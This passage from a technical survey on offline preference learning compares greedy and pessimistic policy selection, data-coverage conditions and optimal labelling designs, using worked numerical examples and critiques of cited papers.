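| Pessimistic | (0.99, 0.11) | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Best | (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The greedy policy moves mostly along the second feature, where the estimate is wrong. The pessimistic policy moves only slightly in that direction, because the penalty rises faster than the estimated gain.

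### What each policy can lose

Let V(π) be a policy's true advantage over the baseline, V̂(π) its estimated advantage and w(π) its uncertainty width. Suppose the ellipsoid contains the true weights, so that V̂(π) is within w(π) of V(π) for every policy. Write π* for the best policy, π_g for the greedy one and π_p for the pessimistic one. The greedy policy's loss splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π_g) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π_g)] + [V̂(π_g) − V(π_g)].

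The middle part is at most zero, because the greedy policy has the highest estimate. The other two are at most the widths of their policies, so

greedy loss ≤ w(π*) + w(π_g).

For the pessimistic policy, V(π_p) is at least its own lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of π*. That in turn is at least V(π*) − 2w(π*), so

pessimistic loss ≤ 2w(π*).

In the two-feature example, the greedy policy lost 0.12 and could have lost up to 0.44. The pessimistic policy lost about 0.002 and could have lost up to 0.10.

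Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, make a similar split for sequences of decisions with directly observed rewards. They call the last part of the greedy loss, the winner's curse, spurious correlation. Subtracting the width removes this part, since a valid lower bound never exceeds the true value. The remaining loss comes from the limited data on the best policy, which they call intrinsic uncertainty. They prove that no method can eliminate it, and that their pessimistic algorithm is optimal in the worst case, up to factors of the number of features and decision steps.

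The two bounds require different data coverage. Nobody knows before labelling which policy will be greedy, so a guarantee for the greedy policy has to assume that w(π) is small for every policy that could be chosen. This is uniform coverage, which Jiang and Xie call all-policy coverage. The pessimistic bound needs only single-policy coverage, meaning that w(π*) is small, even if the widths of other policies are very large.

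The argument for pessimism also works with any other policy π in place of π*, so the pessimistic policy's true advantage is at least V(π) − 2w(π) for every π. If the data cover the best policy poorly but a fairly good one well, the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as the fairly good one. The baseline has a width of zero, so the pessimistic policy is never worse than the baseline as long as the ellipsoid contains the true weights.

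Uniform coverage can require a very large amount of data. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which each sequence of choices leads to a different end point. Text generation has this structure, since each new token produces a new prefix. With only two choices at each of 20 steps, there are about a million possible answers, so any data distribution gives at least one answer a probability of a millionth or less. A policy that always produces that answer has a density ratio of at least a million, meaning the answer is at least a million times likelier under that policy than in the data. A linear reward avoids the problem because answers share features, so a good design can cover every policy with a variance that grows only with d.

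### A case where the greedy policy fails

Zhu and colleagues apply pessimism to human comparisons with a linear reward. They first show that the estimate is consistent in the sense that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward differences over the labelled pairs is at most of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), divided by the smallest value of p(1 − p). This error can be tiny even if the estimate is badly wrong somewhere. If the estimate is off by 1 on a single pair and exact on the others, the root-mean-square error is only 1/√n.

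Their example of greedy failure exploits this. It has one prompt and four answers, with true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B and one is between B and C. C is better than B by 1, but the annotator prefers B with probability 27%. If that happens in the B–C comparison, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive. A and B have this feature and C and D don't, so the greedy policy chooses A or B and loses at least 1 compared with D. The proof also requires the A–B labels not to be too lopsided, which holds at least half the time once n exceeds 500. The greedy policy's expected loss is therefore more than 0.1.

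Zhu and colleagues state this result for one sampling distribution and every n above 1, but their construction changes with n. The B–C pair gets exactly one label, so its share of the data is 1/n. If that share were fixed, the failure would disappear as n grew. If the pair received 1% of 10,000 labels, the chance that most of those 100 labels favoured B would be less than one in a million, and the greedy policy would almost certainly find D.

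The example is a valid lower bound, since lower bounds usually allow the hardest case to depend on n. But it doesn't prove that greedy training keeps failing on a fixed data distribution with full coverage, however large n gets.

Pessimism succeeds on the same data. With C as the baseline, D differs from it only in the second feature, which n − 1 labels cover, so D's width shrinks as 1/√n. The penalties on A and B don't shrink, because they involve the first feature and its single label. In general, Zhu and colleagues bound the pessimistic policy's loss by a constant times

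√((d + log(1/δ))/n) · √(vᵀS⁻¹v),

where v belongs to the best policy and S is the average of zzᵀ over the labelled pairs. This is the bound of twice the width, with S in place of M. If S has no inverse, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it and assume a limit on the length of θ. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor over all problems in which √(vᵀS⁻¹v) for the best policy stays below a given limit.

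Zhu and colleagues penalise a policy's average features, whereas Jin and colleagues penalise each decision separately. Suppose a policy raises a poorly known feature by one unit on half of the prompts and lowers it by one unit on the rest. The changes cancel in v, so they do not affect the averaged penalty. This is correct for the average reward, since any error in the feature's estimated weight cancels too. A penalty on each answer would count both halves. Jiang and Xie call the averaged version a notable improvement, because the data need to cover only one direction, the policy's mean features. However, the guarantee also covers only the average, so answers to some prompts could become much worse.

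### Coverage for other reward functions

Zhan and colleagues extend pessimism to any class of reward functions, including neural networks. They replace the ellipsoid with the set of all reward functions in the class whose log-likelihood on the labels is close to the maximum. They then choose the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline across this set.

Their coverage coefficient replaces √(vᵀS⁻¹v). For a candidate reward function r, let e = r* − r be the amount by which r underrates an answer, where r* is the true reward. The coefficient for a policy π is the largest value, over all r in the class, of

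(E_π[e] − E_baseline[e]) / √(E[(e(y₀) − e(y₁))²]),

or zero if this is never positive. The numerator is the amount by which r underrates the policy's advantage over the baseline. The denominator is the root-mean-square error of r on pairs (y₀, y₁) drawn as in the dataset. The coefficient is large if some reward function agrees closely with the truth on the compared pairs and yet seriously underrates the policy. Functions that overrate the policy don't count, because pessimism suffers only if it undervalues a good policy.

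The loss relative to π is then at most of order

C · κ · √(log N/n),

where C is the coefficient and κ is one over the smallest slope of the logistic function on the possible reward differences. N measures the size of the class, and log N is roughly d for a linear reward. In that case C is at most √(vᵀS⁻¹v), so the result matches the bound of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. If the class contains every possible function and the baseline is the distribution behind one side of the compared pairs, C can be as large as the square root of the largest density ratio between the policy and the distribution behind the other side.

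When labels are given to whole sequences, this ratio is calculated for the whole sequence and can be far larger than the ratio at any single step. A policy that is twice as likely as the data to make each of 20 choices is about a million times as likely to produce the complete sequence. Zhan and colleagues prove that in some problems no method's loss goes to zero as labels accumulate, even though the ratio is small at every step and the reward is a sum over steps.

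The coefficient also depends on the baseline, which appears in the numerator but not in the denominator. If the baseline is the policy π itself, the numerator is zero for every r, so the coefficient is zero without the data providing any information about π. The bound then guarantees only that the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline. A small coefficient can therefore mean either that the labels are informative about a policy or only that the baseline is close to it.

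Changing the baseline can also change the policy that pessimism selects. Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting a constant vector from the features leaves the resulting policy unchanged, but this is true only of the greedy policy. In the two-feature example, suppose the baseline moves one unit along the second feature while the labels and available policies stay the same. The pessimistic policy is then at about (0.32, 0.95) relative to the old baseline, because any larger move back along the second feature would be heavily penalised. Its true advantage over the old baseline is 0.10, compared with 0.30 when pessimism used the old baseline and 0.18 for the greedy policy.

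Zhan and colleagues prefer to use as the baseline a policy that generated one side of the preference data. Training is then guaranteed to do no worse than that policy. They acknowledge that finding the least favourable reward function is computationally hard in general, and suggest turning the likelihood constraint into a penalty. For neural reward models, researchers also use rougher measures of uncertainty, such as disagreement within an ensemble.

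### Is pessimism the best rule?

The pessimistic bound is better than the greedy one when the data cover the best policy well, but this doesn't make pessimism the better choice on every dataset. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare rules for choosing among k options, where option i has nᵢ past observations and an estimated reward μ̂ᵢ. Each rule picks the option with the highest value of

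μ̂ᵢ + α/√nᵢ.

A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule, which favours options with few observations.

They first fix the numbers of observations and compare rules by their largest expected loss over all possible rewards, which is the plain minimax criterion. With α in a suitable range, all three kinds of rule are optimal up to a logarithmic factor, with a worst-case loss of about one over the square root of the smallest nᵢ. The loss depends on the smallest nᵢ because the best option may be the one with the fewest observations. Suppose one option has a well-established reward of 0.5, and another has a single observation and could be worth anything from 0 to 1. The pessimistic rule takes the first option and loses 0.5 if the second is worth 1, while the optimistic rule takes the second and loses 0.5 if it is worth 0. The bound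 of 2w(π*) still holds for pessimism here, but w(π*) is large.

A stricter criterion would require a single rule to come within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem separately. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can do this. For any rule that does well on one problem, there are other problems where its loss is arbitrarily many times that of the best rule.

In their simulations with 100 options, pessimism did best when the data came mostly from one good option, with a few observations of each of the others. Optimism did best when the good options had few observations and the worse ones had many. Situations that favour pessimism become more common as the number of options grows. If a random half of ten options are well observed and the others have one observation each, the pessimistic rule has a smaller upper bound on its loss than the optimistic rule in more than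 99% of cases. With two options, one of them well observed, this is guaranteed in only half of cases.

Xiao and colleagues do find a criterion that favours pessimism. It divides the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's reward when the best option is already known. The pessimistic rule's loss stays within a factor of about √(log n) of this difficulty, where n is the total number of observations, while the losses of the greedy and optimistic rules can exceed it by an arbitrarily large factor. Xiao and colleagues interpret the optimality result of Jin and colleagues similarly, as a minimax result that weights each problem by the variance under the best policy. The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues is likewise restricted to problems in which the data cover the best policy to a given degree. This makes the argument for pessimism slightly circular, since a large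 loss counts for less under these criteria exactly when the best policy is hard to evaluate, which is when pessimism performs badly.

*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) shows that the greedy policy minimises a Bayesian criterion, the loss averaged over a prior distribution of rewards. Given the data, the greedy policy picks the action with the highest expected reward, so no other policy, including the pessimistic one, can have a higher expected reward.

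This greedy policy maximises the posterior mean, which pulls poorly known weights towards the prior, so it differs from the policy that overoptimises a maximum-likelihood reward model. In the two-feature example, suppose each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The estimate of the second weight then shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, while the first barely changes. The greedy policy's true advantage rises from 0.18 to 0.25. This is still below the pessimistic policy's 0.30 in this case, although the greedy policy would do at least as well on average over the prior. The result therefore supports correcting for uncertainty by shrinking the estimate instead of penalising the policy, and it requires a prior that the developer trusts.

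A developer who wants protection against the worst case might not choose the option with the best lower bound either. Jiang and Xie point out that maximising the worst possible reward differs from minimising the worst possible loss, where loss is the shortfall from the better option. In the example with an established reward of 0.5 and an uncertain one between 0 and 1, choosing either option can lose 0.5. Tossing a coin between them loses at most 0.25 on average, but the pessimistic rule always takes the established option.

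Whether pessimism helps in preference training therefore depends on how the labelled answers were produced. If they came from a model that already answers fairly well, the data probably cover some good policies, and most of the poorly covered alternatives are bad. Pessimism did best in the simulations under these conditions. If the labelled answers are all mediocre, pessimism will tend to keep the policy mediocre, and trying policies with less certain reward estimates might be better.

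Pessimism's guarantee against falling below the baseline is useful because overoptimisation can leave a policy worse than it was before training. The greedy and optimistic rules don't offer this guarantee. It holds even if the data doesn't cover the best policy, provided the uncertainty widths are large enough to contain the true error.

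## What happens when designed data and pessimism are combined

Design and pessimism both use vᵀM⁻¹v, but at different stages. A G-optimal design makes the largest zᵀM⁻¹z in the candidate pool as small as possible, and pessimism later subtracts b√(vᵀM⁻¹v/n) from each policy's estimated advantage. A good design therefore shrinks the penalty, and with enough labels pessimism can have very little effect.

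### When the greedy policy is already safe

The lower bound of the pessimistic policy π_p is at least as high as that of the greedy policy π_g. Rearranging this gives

V̂(π_g) − V̂(π_p) ≤ w(π_g) − w(π_p).

The pessimistic rule selects a policy with lower estimated reward only if that policy has a smaller width. If all policies have the same width, the two rules make the same choice, even if that width is large. If the widths differ but none exceeds W, neither rule can lose more than 2W.

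Optimal designs tend to equalise the widths. Under a D-optimal design with near-tied pairs, every pair that receives labels has a scaled variance of exactly d, because the weighted average is d and no pair exceeds it. If each available answer differs from the baseline by one of these pairs, all the answers get the same penalty. Only pairs the design leaves unlabelled can have a smaller penalty. One example is (1, 0) in the earlier three-pair pool, which had half the scaled variance of the other two.

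The number of labels this takes grows quickly with the number of features. The standard error of any covered policy is at most √(4d/n), and the multiplier b is about √d when d is large, so W is roughly 2d/√n. With 36 features and 100,000 labels, W is 0.27. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and the same number of labels, W is about 26, and reducing it to 0.27 would take nearly a billion labels. These are worst-case figures, and a greedy policy may do well with far fewer labels, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

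So the greedy policy is safe if the linear model is right, the design covers every difference the policy can produce, and n is large relative to d (this guarantee requires n to be large relative to d²). Scheid and colleagues rely on these conditions when they collect data with their design and then simply choose the highest estimated reward. They call this step optimistic, although it adds no bonus for uncertainty.

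*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves the usual bounds for the greedy and pessimistic policies, but it also warns that pessimism is harder to implement. One difficulty is allowing for misspecification, since a worst-case allowance can be much too large when the misspecification is small.

The KL penalty can also make a greedy policy safe. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a policy that solves the KL-regularised problem as if the estimated reward were exact. They prove that it requires on the order of 1/ε labels, and coverage of only the optimal policy, to come within ε of the best value of the regularised objective, which includes the KL penalty. Earlier work obtained the same rate with pessimism. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate policy gives each answer a probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference policy's.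 Any two candidates are then within a factor of e^(2/β) of each other, so data that cover one of them cover them all to some extent.

How much this helps depends on β. At β = 1 the factor is 7.4, and single-policy coverage is nearly as good as uniform coverage. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 485 million. The result is a good reason not to add pessimism to a strongly regularised policy, but it has little bearing on a policy that has moved far from the reference.

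### Two answers and 400 labels

To see what each method contributes, suppose a policy must choose between answers B and C. Annotators have provided 400 labels in total, each comparing B or C with a third answer, A. Each label is the difference in reward plus normal noise with standard deviation 2, which makes it about as informative as a preference label on a near-tie. B's true reward is 0.5 higher than A's, and C's is the same as A's.

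If 396 labels go to B and 4 to C, the standard errors are 2/√396 = 0.10 and 2/√4 = 1. The estimate for C minus the estimate for B has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1.005, so the greedy rule picks C, the worse answer, 31% of the time. A pessimistic rule that subtracts two standard errors from each estimate picks C only if C's estimate is ahead by more than 1.8, which happens about 1% of the time.

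If B and C get 200 labels each, both standard errors are 0.14 and the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 0.2. The greedy rule is now wrong 0.6% of the time. Pessimism subtracts the same amount from both estimates, so it makes the same choices as the greedy rule. Xiao and colleagues note that this happens whenever two options have equal numbers of observations.

Pessimism looks much worse if the true rewards are swapped.

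| Labels on B and C | Rule | Errors if B is better by 0.5 | Errors if C is better by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 396 and 4 | Greedy | 31% | 31% |
| 396 and 4 | Pessimistic | 1% | 90% |
| 300 and 100 | Greedy | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 300 and 100 | Pessimistic | 0.2% | 7.6% |
| 200 and 200 | Either | 0.6% | 0.6% |

On the skewed data, the pessimistic rule almost always picks the answer with more labels. If each answer is equally likely to be the better one, the average loss is 0.15 for the greedy rule and 0.23 for the pessimistic rule. Splitting the labels evenly reduces the average loss to 0.003 for both rules.

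No other rule can make up for the skewed data either. Xiao and colleagues prove this type of result with a pair of mirrored problems. In a version adapted to the example, B is worth about 0.5 in both problems, while C is worth about 0 in one and about 1 in the other. The 396 labels on B don't help tell the problems apart, and the greedy rule errs 31% of the time in each. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best test between two hypotheses, any rule that errs less often in one problem must err more often in the other. Pessimism therefore trades one kind of mistake for the other, whereas moving labels from B to C makes both kinds rarer.

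### Choosing annotators as well as comparisons

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, combine designed data and pessimism in one procedure, and their design also covers who labels each comparison. In their model, each annotator has a "rationality" ρ for each type of question and prefers the first answer with probability p = σ(ρθᵀz). A label then contributes ρ²p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the information matrix.

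The most rational annotator isn't always the most informative. For a pair whose rewards differ by 2, an annotator with ρ = 3 picks the better answer 99.8% of the time, so the label is nearly certain in advance. An annotator with ρ = 1.2 picks it 92% of the time and provides about five times as much information about the size of the difference.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Label a small initial set and fit the reward weights.
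2. Let H be the sum of the information from all labels so far. For every available combination of comparison and annotator, calculate ρ²p(1 − p)zᵀH⁻¹z, with p estimated from the current weights.
3. Ask the annotator in the highest-scoring combination to label that comparison, then refit. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.
4. Choose the policy with the highest lower bound on reward, using H to calculate the penalty.

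Adding a label multiplies the determinant of H by one plus the score in step 2, so step 3 always picks the label that raises the determinant most. The method uses H first to choose the labels and then to set the penalty.

Liu and colleagues prove that √n(θ̂ − θ) approaches a normal distribution with covariance M⁻¹, where M is the information matrix of the D-optimal design for the true weights. In the long run, having to estimate p along the way does not reduce precision. The determinant of M is also at least as large as it would be if the procedure chose only the comparisons or only the annotators.

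The second result bounds the pessimistic policy's loss, with probability at least 1 − δ and for large enough n, by

2√((C₁/n)[d log(e + C₂n/d) + log(2/δ)]) · √(uᵀM⁻¹u),

where u is the average feature vector of the best policy, e is the base of natural logarithms, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Apart from the logarithm, the loss shrinks as √(d/n).

The bound is still twice the width, but M now comes from the designed data. A larger determinant doesn't guarantee a smaller uᵀM⁻¹u. For example, changing M from diag(1, 1) to diag(0.5, 4) doubles the determinant but also doubles the variance along the first feature. Liu and colleagues claim only that their design typically reduces the loss.

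Liu and colleagues contrast their result with the example by Zhu and colleagues in which the greedy policy's loss never falls below a constant. The contrast is misleading. In that example, a crucial pair gets only one label however large n is, whereas Liu and colleagues assume that M is positive definite, meaning that the labels cover every direction. Under that assumption, the greedy policy's loss goes to zero too.

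### What the experiments measure

The simulation had five features, 20 annotators and 10,000 candidate comparisons, and each method could label 1,000 of them. For the language model experiment, Liu and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset of human ratings that records who gave each one. They formed 42,306 comparisons, sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and took 3,072 features from Gemma 7B. Each method could use 5,000 labels. The researchers then used the fitted reward model to choose among the two to four existing answers to each question, and averaged the human scores of the chosen answers.

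| What the method selects | Simulation: distance from true weights | PRISM: mean score, batches of 50 | PRISM: mean score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 1.25 | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Comparisons only | 1.48 | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Annotators only | 2.16 | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Comparisons, ignoring p(1 − p) | 1.84 | 68.76 | 68.73 |
| Comparisons, by APO | 1.99 | 66.19 | 66.12 |
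| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 68.71 | 69.27 |

Selecting both did best throughout. In the simulation it reduced the generalised variance, which is the determinant of the estimate's covariance matrix, by a factor of about 34,000 compared with random selection. The determinant multiplies the variances of five directions, so this is about an eightfold reduction per direction. The true weight vector has length 1.12, and even the best method's estimate was further from it than a vector of zeros would have been.

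The gains over random selection on PRISM are about half a point to one point. Selecting only the comparisons did slightly worse than random selection at both batch sizes, so the choice of annotators seems to account for much of the benefit. On RewardBench, a set of tests for reward models, the full method with batches of 50 gave 90.6% accuracy in identifying the preferred answer on the easiest general questions, against 79.0% for random selection. On Python problems, accuracy was 58.0% with the full method and 53.4% with random selection, not far above chance.

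The PRISM experiment tests design but not pessimism, because it selects the answer with the highest estimated reward. Pessimism might matter here, since there are only 5,000 labels for 3,072 features. Even an optimal design with near-tied pairs would leave a standard error of up to 1.6 on some reward differences. With fewer than 3,072 labels, the information matrix has no inverse, so Liu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to make it invertible.

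### A greedy loss that stays constant

Liu and colleagues do compare the greedy and pessimistic policies in one small experiment. They report that the greedy policy's loss stays constant as labels accumulate, even though the error in the estimated weights falls. At first sight this conflicts with the greedy bound. If φ* and φ_g are the features of the best answer and the greedy choice, then

greedy loss ≤ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ(φ* − φ_g) ≤ ‖θ − θ̂‖ · ‖φ* − φ_g‖,

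so the loss has to vanish if the estimation error does. The experiment has four answers, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 1).

| Answer | Features | True reward | Share of sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0, 0.1) | −0.10 | 45% |
| 2 | (0.1, −0.9, 0.1) | −0.09 | 45% |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.1, −0.1) | −0.29 | 10% |
| 4 | (0, 0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 0% |

Answer 4 is the best, any other choice loses at least 0.10, and its features are at most 1.01 from those of any other answer. The greedy policy must therefore choose answer 4 and lose nothing once the estimation error is below about 0.099. A constant loss means the estimation error fell but didn't approach zero.

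This could happen because of how the answers were sampled. Comparisons give information only about differences between feature vectors. The feature vectors of answers 1, 2 and 3 are linearly independent, but their differences span only two dimensions. Comparing these answers therefore gives no information about the direction (18, −2, −1), along which answer 4 differs from all three. M then has no inverse, answer 4 has an unlimited width relative to the others, and the greedy bound doesn't apply. If the fitting procedure returns the shortest weight vector that fits the data, its estimate approaches (0.05, −0.02, 0.94) as labels accumulate. That estimate is still 1.06 away from the true weight vector, and with it the greedy policy chooses answer 2 and loses 0.10 every time.

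This assumes that annotators compared the sampled answers with each other. The supplement describes drawing single answers but does not explain how they were paired. If each sampled answer was compared with an answer whose features are all zero, the labels would cover all three dimensions. The greedy policy would then err in fewer than 1% of runs by 10,000 labels, although a plot that stopped at a few hundred labels could look flat.

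Missing coverage should also hurt pessimism, since the bound for pessimism depends on the width of the best policy. But Liu and colleagues penalise an answer's own features instead of its difference from a baseline, which is equivalent to using an imaginary baseline whose features are all zero. Answer 4 is very close to that baseline. Along the uncovered direction, its features are about 17 times smaller than those of the labelled answers, so its penalty there is much smaller. A large enough penalty would lead the policy to choose answer 4, even though nobody had labelled it. If answer 1 were the baseline, answer 4 would have an unlimited penalty, and the pessimistic policy would lose at least 0.10, just like the greedy one.

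The experiment therefore doesn't show that a greedy policy fails on well-designed data. The main text attributes the estimate to the active selection procedure, but the supplement describes random sampling that deliberately excludes the best answer. If the pool included answer 4, an optimal design over all the pairs would reduce every standard error to at most 0.035 with 10,000 labels. The greedy policy would then choose the wrong answer less than 1% of the time.

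### Uncertainty that labels cannot reduce

Pessimism has a clearer role when labels can reduce only part of the uncertainty. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) studies sequences of decisions, such as the treatment of a patient in intensive care. The developer has records of past treatment but can't try new treatments, and the records contain no rewards. Clinicians can say which of two courses of treatment they prefer. More of these preferences will improve the reward estimate, but they won't show how a patient responds to a drug that isn't in the records.

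Their method, Sim-OPRL, treats the two kinds of uncertainty in opposite ways:

1. Fit a model of the transitions (how each action changes the patient's state) to the records, and measure how uncertain it is in each state.
2. For each reward function that is still plausible, find the best policy under it in the learned model, with a penalty for poorly known transitions.
3. Among these policies, find the two whose simulated results are hardest to rank given the labels so far. Show a person one simulated trajectory from each and ask which is better.
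4. Refit the reward and repeat until the query budget runs out. Then train a final policy with penalties for uncertainty about both rewards and transitions.

Pace and colleagues bound the final policy's loss by the sum of a transition term and a reward term. If people compare trajectories taken from the records, the reward term includes a coverage coefficient like that of Zhan and colleagues, which can be very large. If they compare simulated trajectories, this coefficient does not appear, because the queries come from policies that might be optimal. The transition term, ε_T, depends only on the records. To reach a total loss of ε, the method needs a number of labels proportional to 1/(ε − ε_T)², so if ε_T is half of ε, it needs four times as many labels as it would with a perfect transition model.

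The experiments measured how many preference labels it took to get within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over six runs.

| Environment | Most uncertain pairs from the records | Sim-OPRL | Queries from the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (a small test problem) | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| MiniGrid, four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 71 | 50 | 36 |
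| Sepsis simulation | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The last column comes from a method that can act in the real environment and so improve its transition model as it learns. Its advantage is largest for sepsis, where Sim-OPRL needs three times as many labels. In the star problem, performance fell when Pace and colleagues removed the transition penalty from the final policy. It also fell when they removed the penalty from the simulations, because people then labelled trajectories that the model couldn't predict reliably.

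With language models, the transitions are known, because adding a token to a text has a known result, and only the reward is uncertain. While labels can still be collected, uncertainty about the difference in reward between two responses is a good reason to request a comparison. Once the data are fixed, new labels can't reduce that uncertainty, but a penalty can at least stop the policy from relying on uncertain reward estimates.

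## When covering every direction and covering one policy diverge

A design that covers every direction makes all policies safe to evaluate, whereas pessimism needs good coverage of only one good policy. One dataset can be better than another for the first aim but worse for the second, even if the reward model has exactly the right form and the only source of error is a shortage of labels.

### A hundred answers and 400 labels

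Suppose a developer has 100 candidate answers to one prompt, and annotators compare each of them with a fixed answer A, which the policy may also choose. One candidate, B, has a reward of 1, while A and the other 99 candidates have a reward of 0. Each label is the reward difference plus normal noise with standard deviation 2, and the budget is 400 labels. Each candidate has its own feature, so M is diagonal and the reward estimate for a candidate with m labels has a standard error of 2/√m.

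| | 4 labels on each answer | 301 labels on B, 1 on each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error for B | 1 | 0.12 |
| Standard error for each other answer | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of the variances (A-criterion) | 100 | 396 |
| Smallest eigenvalue of M (E-criterion) | 0.0025 | 0.0006 |
| Determinant of M, relative to the even split (D-criterion) | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁸ |

The even split is better by all these criteria. It is also better by the G-criterion, because its largest variance is 1, compared with 4 for the concentrated data. The gap in the determinant looks especially large because the determinant multiplies across 100 directions. By that measure, the concentrated data are only as informative as about a quarter as many evenly spread labels. But vᵀM⁻¹v for a policy that always answers B is 75 times smaller with the concentrated data.

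A pessimistic rule can subtract 3.5 standard errors from each estimate, about the margin needed for simultaneous 95% intervals for 100 answers. A's reward is known to be 0, so the rule switches from A to another answer only if that answer's lower bound is positive.

| Labels | Good answer | Greedy rule picks it | Pessimistic rule picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on each answer | B | 8% | 0.6% |
| 301 on B, 1 on each other | B | almost never | 99% |
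| 301 on B, 1 on each other | one of the other 99 | 3% | 0.1% |

With the even split, the highest estimate among the 99 worthless answers is about 2.5 on average, so the greedy rule usually picks one of them. The pessimistic rule stays with A 97% of the time, because it would switch to B only if B's estimate exceeded 3.5. Neither rule does well, and the greedy rule would need more than 7,000 evenly spread labels to find B 95% of the time.

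With the concentrated data, B's lower bound is about 0.6. Each of the other 99 answers would need its single label to be above 7.6 to beat that bound, and the chance that any of them does is about 0.7%. The greedy rule does even worse than before, because the highest estimate for a worthless answer is now about 5. Xiao and colleagues' bound on the greedy rule's loss is small only if the data cover some good option and every option worse than it.

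The result depends on how tight the bound is. The confidence ellipsoid for 100 features has a multiplier of about 11, which gives B a width of 1.3. A pessimistic rule with that multiplier would nearly always stay with A, even with 301 labels on B.

The Bayesian greedy policy from *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* can use the concentrated data without pessimism. It almost always chooses B when its prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, but only about half the time when the standard deviation is 1.

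The last row of the table shows the risk of concentrating labels. Suppose the developer must divide the labels in advance. If the developer gives B more than about an 8% chance of being the good answer, concentrating the labels and using the pessimistic rule finds the good answer more often than splitting them evenly and using the greedy rule. If every answer is equally likely to be the good one, the even split is better.

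### Data from a good policy

If a good policy generates the answers, most of the labels will fall on good answers, even without deliberate design. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, call such concentrated data expert data and contrast it with data that cover all actions uniformly. They measure a policy's coverage by C, the largest density ratio of the policy to the data. For a policy that always gives the same answer, C is one divided by that answer's share of the labels. In the example, concentrating the labels reduces C for B from 100 to 1.3 and raises it for every other answer from 100 to 400.

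Rashidinejad and colleagues study rewards that the learner observes directly. With N observations of k options, they bound the pessimistic rule's expected loss relative to any option by a constant times √(C log(2Nk)/N), where C is that option's coverage coefficient. The greedy rule can fail even if the best option supplies over 90% of the data, though the problem they use to show this, like the one Zhu and colleagues use, can change with N.

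If the best option supplies more than half the data, choosing the option with the most observations works even better, with an error probability that falls exponentially with N. In the 100-answer example, this rule picks B without using the labels' values, so much of the pessimistic rule's success comes from the decision to put 301 labels on B. But if B's true reward were −1, the pessimistic rule would use those values and stay with A, while the most-labelled rule would still choose B and lose 1 compared with A.

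Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, with a single prompt, no one setting of the penalty is optimal both for expert data and for broader data. With S prompts, where S is at least 2, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to logarithmic factors for every C. Its loss is then of order

√(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N.

As the data approach pure expert data, C approaches 1 and the loss falls as 1/N instead of 1/√N. This analysis treats every prompt separately, so for a language model with many prompts, the bound is useful only when labels far outnumber prompts.

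A policy can also be compared with the one that generated the data. A policy that chose answers in proportion to their number of labels would have an average reward of 0.75 with the concentrated data and 0.01 with the even split. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, use this comparison alongside loss relative to the best option. They consider a learner that starts with a fixed dataset and then collects more rewards. Over a long period, an optimistic learner can discover good options missing from the original data. Over a short period, which offline preference training resembles, pessimism is preferable because an optimistic learner may use its only turn on an option that nobody has tried.

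### Designs that target particular comparisons

Some designs maximise precision in chosen directions instead of all of them. The c-optimal design minimises cᵀM⁻¹c for a single vector c. If c represents B's advantage over A in the 100-answer example, this design puts all 400 labels on B. M is then singular, so the design has the lowest possible score on the D- and E-criteria. A pessimistic rule that assigns unlimited uncertainty to unlabelled answers would still choose B almost every time.

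V-optimality minimises the (possibly weighted) average of vᵀM⁻¹v over a set of target vectors v. This average equals trace(WM⁻¹), where W is the weighted average of vvᵀ. Here every answer has its own feature, so each answer's optimal share of labels is proportional to the square root of its weight. If B has half the total weight and the other 99 answers share the rest equally, B gets 9% of the labels. For 301 labels on B and one on each other answer to be optimal, B would need 99.9% of the weight.

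The most useful labels do not always involve good answers. Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, study how to find the best option when rewards are linear in known features. In their simulation, the reward of the second-best option is only 0.0001 lower than that of the best, and the two differ almost entirely in the second feature. The most useful option to sample is therefore one that isolates this feature, even though its reward is zero. Sampling only the best option would give almost no information about which of the two is better.

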